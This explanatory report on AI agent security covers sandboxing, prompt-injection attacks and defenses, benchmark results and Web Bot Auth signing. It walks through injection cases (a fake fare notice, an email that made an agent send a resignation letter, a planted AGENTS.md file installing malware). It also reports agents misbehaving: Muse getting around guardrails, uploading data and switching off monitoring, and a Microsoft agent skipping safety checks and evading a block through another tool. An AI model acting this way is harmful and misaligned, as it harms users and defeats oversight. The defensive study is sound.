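Like other modern sites, the booking site also loads images, scripts and payment forms from other companies' servers. If the proxy blocks one of those servers, the seat map may not appear. Some of them belong to hosting companies with thousands of customers, so one entry on the list of allowed destinations can give the agent access to many unrelated sites.

Muse has separate read and write permissions, so an agent can be given less than full access to a user's mail. For the ticket errand, the agent needs to send one message and doesn't need to read old mail, except to look up the colleague's address. Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Without that precaution, access to the mailbox could also give access to many of the user's other accounts.

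A list of destinations can't enforce the $200 limit, because a $240 purchase goes to the same address as a $190 one. Web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read little more than that address. To enforce the limit, the proxy has to decrypt the request, or another program has to check the agent's next action before the browser sends anything.

### Muse Secure VM and the dots' computers

Meta built such a check into Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent might be under attack at any time. Each user has a separate virtual machine, which also stores that user's data and credentials. Inside it, Muse runs in a container with its tools and working files, and the security programs that check Muse run outside that container. Even if Muse has administrator's rights in the container, it doesn't have them on the rest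 of the machine.

Muse and its guards still share a kernel, the weakness that led Microsoft to reject containers. Meta reduces the risk by blocking some requests from programs in the container to the kernel. A program that broke out of the container would be in the same virtual machine as one user's most sensitive data, but it would have to escape that machine to reach anyone else's.

Meta says that Sentinel, the separate checking agent, must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel looks for a policy that already permits the action and asks the user if it finds none. By November, users could decide for many tasks how long a permission lasts. Sentinel also checks the information Muse sends against the permissions the user has granted. In the ticket errand, it could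 therefore stop an email to the colleague that included a bank balance, even if the user had allowed Muse to send the itinerary.

A gate like this only works if it covers every way the agent can act. Microsoft found that its own agent could carry out a blocked action by using another tool that the check did not cover, and has since closed that gap. Muse is a difficult case because it can write new connectors for services that Meta did not set up.

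Meta had delayed Muse's release in April to make it more secure, but staff were still reporting faults in the week of the September launch, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). When one tester asked about toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed personal photos from the tester's iCloud account. An earlier version of the story, NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, also reports that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. A virtual machine does little to prevent either fault once the user has connected the account. The unauthorized upload is more worrying for Meta's design because Sentinel is supposed to prevent it.

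Another employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. No data leaked, but a traveler waiting for a cheap fare would have believed the agent was still watching. Meta did not comment to Reuters on the individual cases.

On September 21, less than two weeks after the launch, someone revealed another security flaw, and Meta patched it, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern*. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting such flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the second reward suggests that Meta expects some attacks to succeed and considers them serious even when they harm only one person.

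OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before it acts. Users can open the dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. OpenAI plans to let users run teams of dots. A dot that handles invoices could then use a separate disk from one that books travel, much as in Rutkowska's scheme. But if the user connects both to the same mailbox, each can read mail meant for the other.

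Engadget reports that users can also connect a dot to their own PC and let it control that machine. The separate cloud computer then no longer protects the files on the PC, so their protection depends on rules about what the dot may do. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* describes one such rule, which requires the dot to get explicit consent before it changes a password or permanently deletes data.

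### What survives the session

Claude.ai's container and its files last for only one session. A planted file therefore can't affect the next session, but unfinished work is also lost. Muse and dots have to keep their state so that they can do things like watch a fare for a week.

The information an agent saves can create a security risk even without an attacker. Microsoft's agent found a password that a customer had left in stored code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note didn't help, because the password was now in two more places where nobody would think to look for it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes such secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

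Another time, the same agent was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered an earlier shutdown that had been safe, decided this one looked similar, and went ahead. Its memory was accurate, but it used an old result in place of a check it could no longer run. An agent that books tickets could do the same by relying on last week's fare if the booking site stopped loading.

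Meta lets users read and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or reset it to delete all of its memories. Editing works well for errors the user can recognize, such as a wrong seat preference. A reset is more reliable after an attack because it doesn't depend on finding the bad entry, but it also deletes the good ones.

When several people share an agent, Microsoft uses each person's role to decide which memories they can see or change. Otherwise, a junior employee could teach the agent a habit that it later followed while working for an administrator.

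### What a company's security team can no longer see

Many companies install monitoring software on every employee's computer to look for signs of an attack, such as a program reading files it has no reason to read. The isolation of Cowork's virtual machine also keeps this software out. The software can detect one large program running, but not whether the agent inside is summarizing a report or copying the customer list. When companies asked Anthropic about this, it offered event logs that administrators can collect afterwards. These logs help investigators, but they don't let anyone stop the copying while it is happening.

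Running the agent outside the isolated environment would make its activity visible again but remove the protection. Another option is to build monitoring into the system that provides the isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a combination of new Windows containers for agents and Agent 365, a product that lets a company's IT staff see and control what agents do. Microsoft can do this because it makes the operating system. An agent provider would have to send its records to the monitoring products its customers already use.

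Employers can see even less of what cloud agents do. If an employee uses a personal phone to connect a work mailbox to Muse, the agent reads the mail on a machine in Meta's data center, where the employer has no software. The employee can see a full record of Muse's actions, but the employer can't unless the employee shares it.

Meta has more access than the employer does. Its policies forbid staff from looking inside users' virtual machines, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, has acknowledged that it is technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta planned to offer a Confidential VM later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. This would protect the user's mail from Meta, but it would also make it harder for Meta to find out what had happened inside the machine after an attack, unless the user agreed to share the records.

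## Protecting the agent from hostile web content

Containment limits the damage a misled agent can do, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page, email or file that the agent reads. Egress control often can't help, because the agent does the harm through websites and accounts that the user deliberately gave it access to.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens. The provider's standing rules usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent has read so far, such as the text of a booking page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the user's words more weight than text from third parties. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

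Web developers dealt with an older version of this problem in databases. If a visitor typed a database command into a search box, a carelessly built site would run it. Developers fixed this by sending the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent way to receive untrusted text separately from instructions. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds on a page, because legitimate pages contain many of them. To buy a ticket on a booking site, for example, it has to follow instructions to choose a seat or enter the date in a certain format.

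Suppose the booking site in the train errand shows travelers' reviews beside the fares. The cheapest ticket costs $120 and a flexible one costs $195. A stranger posts a review that starts with a remark about legroom, then imitates an official notice, claiming that the cheapest fare isn't valid that day and that booking assistants should choose the flexible one. The agent captures the page, so the model receives the review together with the fares. If the model mistakes the notice for information from the site, it clicks on the $195 ticket. The purchase is under the user's $200 limit, goes to an approved address, and appears in the site's records as an ordinary sale, so the user may never find out about the lost $75.

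The attacker in this example doesn't own the site or know the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it and follows the attacker's instructions.

### What an attacker can gain

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can access something private and has a way to send it out. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The user may still get a good summary and so not notice the theft. In a public contest held by the security company Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, and contestants achieved this 8,648 times.

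An agent can make a wrong purchase only if it has the authority to pay. The user may notice the charge on a statement, whereas stolen messages leave no such trace.

A web page can bias an agent's recommendations even if the agent has no access to private data and no permission to act. Suppose a hotel's page contains text that leads agents to rank the hotel first. A filter on the agent's actions would not catch this, because the agent only reports a ranking and the user makes the booking. The line between an attack and ordinary marketing is also hard to draw, since hotels have always written flattering descriptions of themselves. Gray Swan's benchmark covers harms that are hard to reverse, such as data theft, destroyed data and unintended payments, so a low score on it is little evidence of whether an agent's shopping advice is sound.

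### Training the model to resist

Developers need examples of attacks to train a model to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds attacks on the agent in its web browser, Atlas, by using reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, repeating this several times before it submits a final version. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who don't see it.

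One attack it found used a planted email. The user had asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on that, the agent opened the email, took its contents for instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against attacks of this kind and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

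Training a model on a larger collection of attacks doesn't always give it a better defense. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attackers against the same small model on 560 tasks. One attacker, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, the new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the other. Those figures come from only 40 tasks, which the team had picked because simple attacks already worked on them, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defense in three of the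 four setups.

The researchers think the attackers got stuck rewording tricks that already worked, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, so the model trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks. Their system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique, gives the attacker extra reward for a new one, and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, worked less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, so training can make successful attacks rare and difficult but can't rule them out.

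### Filters on the way in and on the way out

A second program can look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Anthropic runs such programs, which it calls probes, on the results of the agent's tool calls. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that examines each action the agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both. This works better than one filter if the two make different mistakes, which they probably do to some extent because one checks incoming text and the other checks proposed actions.

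Safeguards against hostile web content vary a good deal in how well they work. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones.

Filters also discard useful material. PromptGuard, a detection tool, throws away any email or document it flags, including whatever the agent needed from it. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks. An attacker could plant suspicious content on a competitor's review page to stop an agent from buying from that competitor.

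Anthropic also uses classifiers to block help with hacking and biological weapons. When one of them stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older model often answers instead. In one test on coding tasks, about 64% of the requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful injections were against that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact. Until that is fixed, an attacker may be able to weaken an agent's defenses by planting text that looks like a request for hacking help.

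### Separating the plan from the page

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design in which no model that has read untrusted text decides what the agent does. CaMeL uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For the train errand, the program would fetch the fares for a given date, buy the cheapest ticket if it costs less than $200, look up the colleague in the address book and send the itinerary. The second model reads the web pages and extracts values such as a price or a departure time, but it has no tools and can't add a step to the program.

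Ordinary software runs the program and records where every value came from, so it can enforce rules that don't depend on either model's judgment. For example, a rule might permit an email only if the address came from the user or the address book. If a planted review contains another address, the software blocks any email to it.

This guarantees that text on a page can't create a new action or redirect the itinerary, but the text can still supply a false value. For example, the fake notice about fares could lead the second model to mark the $120 ticket as unavailable, and the program would then buy the $195 one. Biased recommendations get through for the same reason.

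CaMeL also completed fewer of the tasks in AgentDojo, 77% with its guarantee in place compared with 84% for a system without the defense. The gap would probably be wider on unfamiliar websites, because a browsing agent normally chooses each click based on the screen the last click produced, and a program written in advance can't account for a pop-up or a redesigned checkout. Connectors suit CaMeL better because their functions are known before the task starts.

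### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

A cheaper rule needs no new software. An agent shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world in the same session, unless somebody reviews its actions before it takes them. The programmer Simon Willison calls a version of this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes the worst thefts impossible. For example, an agent without access to private data can't leak it, even if it reads a hostile page.

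The train errand has all three. The mailbox is private, strangers wrote parts of the booking page, and the agent can pay and send email. A provider could split the errand into two sessions. The first searches for fares without logging in and has no access to the mailbox. It hands back only a train number, a time and a price. After the user approves those, the second session buys that ticket and sends the itinerary. The handover has to be that narrow because a free-text summary could carry the planted instructions into the second session, as could a poisoned memory shared by both sessions.

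OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites when a task doesn't need an account, give it specific jobs instead of asking it to deal with the inbox as it sees fit, and check the actions it asks them to confirm. The first two measures reduce what an attack can reach. The third is weaker because a user asked to approve a $195 ticket has no reason to suspect that a $120 one exists, unless the screen lists the fares the agent rejected.

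The rule's main weakness is that it excludes much of what people want a personal agent to do. Answering email, for example, necessarily involves private data, text from strangers and outgoing messages. Providers can ask the user to approve every step, but this removes most of the convenience.

### What the tests measured

Attack success rates for current models range from zero to more than 50%, depending largely on the attacker and the setting. All the Fable 5.1 results below come from Anthropic. The figures for Opus 4.8, an earlier 2026 model, are from the system card, as reported by VentureBeat.

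| Test | Model | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark: 37 scenarios, attacks collected from contests | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not part of the test |
| Browser: 129 environments, professional attackers | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser: 110 environments, 10 attempts in each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Controlling a desktop by screenshot: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts in each | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
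| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts in each | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| The same coding scenarios with a stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The last two rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, the change was even larger, from 2.68% to 90.93% without safeguards. Both attackers had trained on the same scenarios they were tested on, which real criminals usually can't do, and Anthropic regards the second attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. Still, someone who saw only the first result for Opus 5 would have thought it nearly immune.

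The two browser rows aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic developed the attacks in the second test against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. The second test therefore measures whether known attacks still work, and an attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly might do better. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, if the attempts were independent.

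Benchmarks also change without being renamed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figure of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added new contest attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, covers newer models. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaks data, runs ransomware or does similar damage. With five attempts per case, the attack success rate was 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. The margins of error are wide, about four percentage points either way for Astra and Fable, so the test doesn't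 show which of those two is more resistant.

This ranking conflicts with Gray Swan's, in which every Claude model did better than every rival tested. The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. The two tests used different tasks and mostly different models, and neither company's attacks are a fair sample of what criminals will write. A buyer can safely conclude that Grok 4.5 was a poor choice for reading strangers' email, but the ranking of the best models is much less certain.

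OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections typed directly into a chat better than those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The weaker result is the relevant one for a browsing agent, because web pages are outside content.

### From one attempt to millions of users

Even a 0.1% success rate per attempt would give an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^100). Rounding affects this estimate: the 0.1% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark is rounded from five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which would lower the chance over 100 attempts to 6.8%.

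Real attempts aren't independent, so estimates that assume independence can be far off. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, fell for 4.7% of single attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

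This is probably because the average combines easy and hard cases. If 99 of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and one breaks on a tenth of attempts, the average success rate is 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each, the weak scenario has almost certainly broken and the others haven't, so about 1% of scenarios have broken, rather than the 9.5% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance. But an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed the independent figure. In Gray Swan's contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and they kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end.

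The same unevenness matters when an attacker sends one text to many people. At a 0.1% success rate, a million planted emails would hijack a thousand agents on average. But these agents may all run the same model, so one wording might fail on nearly all of them while another works on a large share. An attacker can test wordings on a personal account first and send only the most effective.

The risk to users also depends on how often their agents encounter attacks, which success rates don't measure. Going by Meta's autumn figures, roughly 2.5 million people use Muse on a given day. Suppose an agent with that many daily users does one task a day for each, one task in a thousand involves a planted instruction, and 0.1% of those attacks succeed. Attackers would then hijack two or three tasks a day, or about 900 a year. If attacks became a hundred times more common, they would hijack about 90,000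 a year, even with the same model and the same success rate.

### Attacks seen in use

Until 2026, most known injections were demonstrations by researchers. Brave, a browser company, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet and warned that all AI browsers were exposed to this kind of attack (Fortune, 2025). *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser.

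That same month, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, criminals were developing tools for prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Neither finding establishes how many agents followed injected instructions.

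Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which programmers leave instructions for them. The security company Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. Its instructions were to install malware and hand over session tokens, the secrets that keep a user logged in. The company stopped the attack before it did serious damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The researchers don't know how the file got there, but suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it. They reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. There is no simple bug to patch, because the agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files. For now, the researchers advise against starting an agent in the Downloads folder.

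Attackers also put instructions into the tools that agents use. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions, and 16% ran code as soon as they were installed or loaded. Among flagged skills, the shares were 26% and zero, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how likely a randomly chosen tool is to be hostile. They do suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss much of the problem in this kind of software.

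### Can anyone solve it?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, prompted by a result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result has held up fairly well so far. In the September test, with all safeguards on, nobody hijacked Opus 5 in a browser. But the stronger coding attacker, with probes running, succeeded against the same model on 18.21% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. These results suggest only that Anthropic has made one kind of product very hard to attack with the methods known in mid-2026.

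OpenAI's comparison with scams fits the model itself. A model that judges text by its meaning can make mistakes, much as a careful employee sometimes believes a forged invoice, and attackers can search for those mistakes with the same reinforcement learning that defenders use. OpenAI aims to find attacks before attackers do and to make them expensive. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, a response by security researchers, praises that work but still treats Atlas as untrustworthy.

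The argument for system design is that if some attacks will always get through to the model, the important protections have to work after it has been fooled. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its March 2026 guidance, as summarized by the security company Penligent, advises developers to limit what a successful manipulation can do rather than rely on recognizing every malicious input. CaMeL's rule about email addresses and the split between searching and buying both limit damage in this way, and a more persuasively worded attack doesn't weaken either.

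Protecting the agent by design makes more sense than relying on training and filters when a task's steps are known in advance. If the agent only has to buy one ticket and tell one colleague, a provider could make it impossible for an attacker to steal the user's email, with little inconvenience to the user. Nobody can write the program in advance for an open-ended request, such as looking after an inbox for a week, so the user depends on training and filters that usually work. Neither approach does much to prevent the agent from buying the flexible fare, because the purchase was allowed and within the price limit, and the agent's only mistake was believing a review.

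## Showing websites who is behind the agent

Site operators have reason to be wary of the agents that visit them. When an agent opens the booking site in the train errand, the operator may want to know whether the visitor is software, which provider runs it, which user sent it, and what that user told it to do. What the operator needs to know depends on its purpose. An operator who only wants to keep the servers from overloading can slow down any visitor that makes too many requests without identifying it, as Nottingham points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026). An operator handling a complaint about a wrong ticket needs to know whose agent bought it and what limits the user had set.

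### What operators have relied on

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser and the operating system. The visitor's software writes this text, so any program can identify itself as Chrome or Google's crawler. According to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Amazon's main complaint against Perplexity is that its browser, Comet, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome. A misleading string isn't always meant to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that many agents run a real copy of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome, and want to identify themselves that way so that pages display properly.

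Operators can also check the network address a request came from, which works fairly well for search engines. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, confirmed a visit from the Russian search engine Yandex by looking up the visitor's address, which led to a machine name ending in yandex.com. Checking addresses works less well for an agent on rented cloud servers, because the agent loses any reputation it has built up when its address changes. Nottingham notes that when an operator blocks a shared address, people blocked by mistake get no explanation.

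Website operators use a robots.txt file to list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The file doesn't identify the bots that visit, and it can't stop a bot that ignores it. In July 2025, Needham and Craig of the BBC reported in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that about 23% of requests to bbc.com came from bots, even though the BBC used robots.txt to turn bots away. They added that poor identification made the scale of this traffic hard to assess.

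A CAPTCHA tries to tell only whether a visitor is software, and Srinivasan notes that AI systems can now solve many of the image puzzles. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would turn away agents sent by paying customers. Maynard, a security director at Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, says shoppers complain that their agents can't complete purchases. Usually the shop's bot defenses had blocked the agent as an automated tool, without the shop having decided to exclude it. People have to solve the puzzles too. Willison had to solve a particularly hard one to use Microsoft's tool for checking whether a visitor was really Bing's crawler.

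### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a provider prove that a request came from its agent. It uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The provider signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. A password would be simpler, but the provider would have to share it with every website, and any of them could then pose as the agent.

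The provider publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software puts together a short text from chosen parts of the request. The text has to include the site the agent is visiting, the address of the provider's key, the time of signing, an expiry time and a code identifying the key. The software signs this text with the matching private key, using the method in RFC 9421, a February 2024 standard for signing web requests, and sends the signature with the request.

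The site's software reads the provider's address from the request and fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed any of the signed parts or used a different private key. The software also rejects expired signatures.

Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until a signature expires, someone who had copied it could send it again. To prevent this, the signed text can include a nonce, a random string meant for a single use. A site that records the nonces it has seen can refuse a request that repeats one. This is a burden for a large site because all its servers have to share the record. Meunier and Major leave each site to decide whether to require nonces.

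Sometimes the site can't complete the check, for example because the provider's website is down and the key is unavailable. Meunier and Major advise operators to treat such a request as unverified, since an outage isn't evidence of fraud.

A stolen private key is more serious. The provider can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will keep using their saved copies until those expire. In the draft's example, a copy lasts a day, so a thief could pose as the agent for up to a day after the provider removed the key.

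Most website operators won't have to build signature checks themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that automatically check OpenAI's signatures for the websites they serve.

### A request from ChatGPT agent

In August 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operated a browser in the cloud, to visit a page that recorded everything the browser sent. The user-agent string described Chrome on a Mac, but another line of the same request gave the operating system as Linux. Willison at first thought the agent was hiding its identity, then noticed the signature.

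| Part of the signature data | What Willison recorded | What a site can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key location | chatgpt.com | Fetch OpenAI's public key |
| Signed parts of the request | The site's name, the method, the path and the key location | Detect a change to any of them |
| Time of signing | 1754340838 | Check that the signature is recent |
| Expiry time | 1754344438 | Refuse the signature after that |
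| Nonce | A long random string | Refuse a second request with the same string |
| Key identifier | A code calculated from the key | Pick the right key if OpenAI has published several |

The two times are given in seconds since the start of 1970. The signature was valid for one hour, from 20:53:58 to 21:53:58 UTC on August 4. The request reached Willison's hosting service about two seconds after OpenAI signed it.

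The method is the type of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form, and the path is the part of the web address after the site's name. Signing both means that a copied signature works only for the same type of request to the same page. If OpenAI had signed only the site's name, someone could have copied the signature from a request to read a train timetable and used it on a request to cancel a booking at the same site, although they would still have needed the customer's login.

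Even so, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where a browser usually puts the contents of a form, which on a booking site might include the travel date and the passenger's name. A provider can add a fingerprint of the body to the signed text, but the draft doesn't require it. OpenAI hadn't signed the user-agent string either, so the valid signature was no evidence that the browser was running on a Mac.

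Willison called the signature a "rock-solid" way to identify ChatGPT agent. About a minute after the agent visited the test pages, search engine crawlers began to arrive. They came because Willison had once switched on a Cloudflare feature that alerts search engines to changed pages. Willison identified every visitor correctly but misjudged why the crawlers had come, and announced online that the agent seemed to be leaking the pages' addresses.

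### An unfinished standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on October 23, 2025, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group missed its April 2026 target for submitting its main specifications for final review and its August target for submitting its operational guidance. On September 1 it adopted Meunier and Major's draft, its first official document, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. The group now controls the draft, but the details can still change before it becomes a standard. The header Willison recorded uses a format that the current draft no longer allows agents to send, although sites may accept it. Nottingham's draft, which describes the group's disagreements about the protocol's purpose, lapsed in October.

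Use of the protocol is uneven. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent and advises operators to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings for now, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. *Detectable AI Agent Bots*, a directory from Fingerprint, a company that sells software for identifying website visitors, lists agents from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, xAI and Manus as signed, but lists the identity of Muse, Instinct and Claude Code as unknown. Muse also alters browser details that detection tools look for, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic*. When Amazon blocked Muse in September, it complained that the agent had not identified itself.

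### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major write that the signature does not show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. The working group's IETF charter excludes both identifying the user and defining a standard vocabulary for a bot's intentions.

The signals available to the booking site therefore answer different questions:

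| Signal | Is it software? | Which provider? | Which user? | What was it told to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the visitor admits it | Only the visitor's claim | No | No |
| Network address | Sometimes | If the provider publishes its addresses | No | No |
| CAPTCHA | Unreliably | No | No | No |
| Account login | No | No | The account holder | No |
| Valid signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |

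By combining a signature with the customer's login, the operator can answer the first three questions. It still can't see the user's instructions.

When users aren't logged in, a website's operator can't tell one provider's users apart by signature. Dots sign their requests under the same identity as ChatGPT agent, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots*. Suppose one person's dot is checking fares for a trip while another person has told ChatGPT agent to copy the site's entire price list. Both agents' requests carry valid OpenAI signatures, so blocking that identity to stop the copying would also block the traveler's dot.

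A website can learn even less from a missing signature. An unsigned visitor could be a person, a scraper that copies pages in bulk, or a personal agent whose provider has chosen not to sign. Most people's browsers don't sign their requests, so specification.website warns operators against blocking unsigned traffic by default.

### Why dots sign only in the cloud

Dots sign their requests when they browse from OpenAI's cloud, but not when they use a computer that the user has connected. Maynard points out that OpenAI itself advises users to ask their dot to try the connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser.

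The need to protect the private key probably explains the difference. In the cloud, OpenAI controls the machine that signs. If it put the key on users' computers, anyone who extracted it could sign requests as OpenAI. The computer could instead send each request to OpenAI for signing, but loading one page can take dozens of requests, and each would have to wait. OpenAI would also have to trust the computer to submit only the dot's requests and not the user's. OpenAI could also give every computer its own key, but that key would identify the same user at every site, and Meunier and Major warn that keys tied to individuals make tracking possible.

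A dot on the user's computer looks much like the user to the booking site. It may have the same browser, home network address and cookies that the user had when they last bought a ticket. So if the site's operator blocks the signed version of a dot, the same dot can return unsigned a minute later.

Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. Signing is voluntary, so the protocol depends on site operators giving providers a reason to sign. If sites mostly block signed agents while letting unsigned ones through, a provider has good reason to stop signing.

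### Identifying the agent and the person responsible

Several proposals would give a site more information than the provider's name. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes the most modest, a "Signature Agent Card" in which an agent's operator declares its own identity, the agent's purpose and the expected rate of requests. The site could compare the stated rate with the agent's behavior, but would mostly have to trust the stated purpose.

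Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an agent, meaning one copy with its own user, tools and history. The booking site could then block the agent copying its price list without blocking every other agent from OpenAI. Unlike an OAuth token, an ID could also link an agent to the helper agents it starts. If an agent splits a harmful job among ten helpers, each helper's share might look harmless until somebody traces all ten to the agent that started them.

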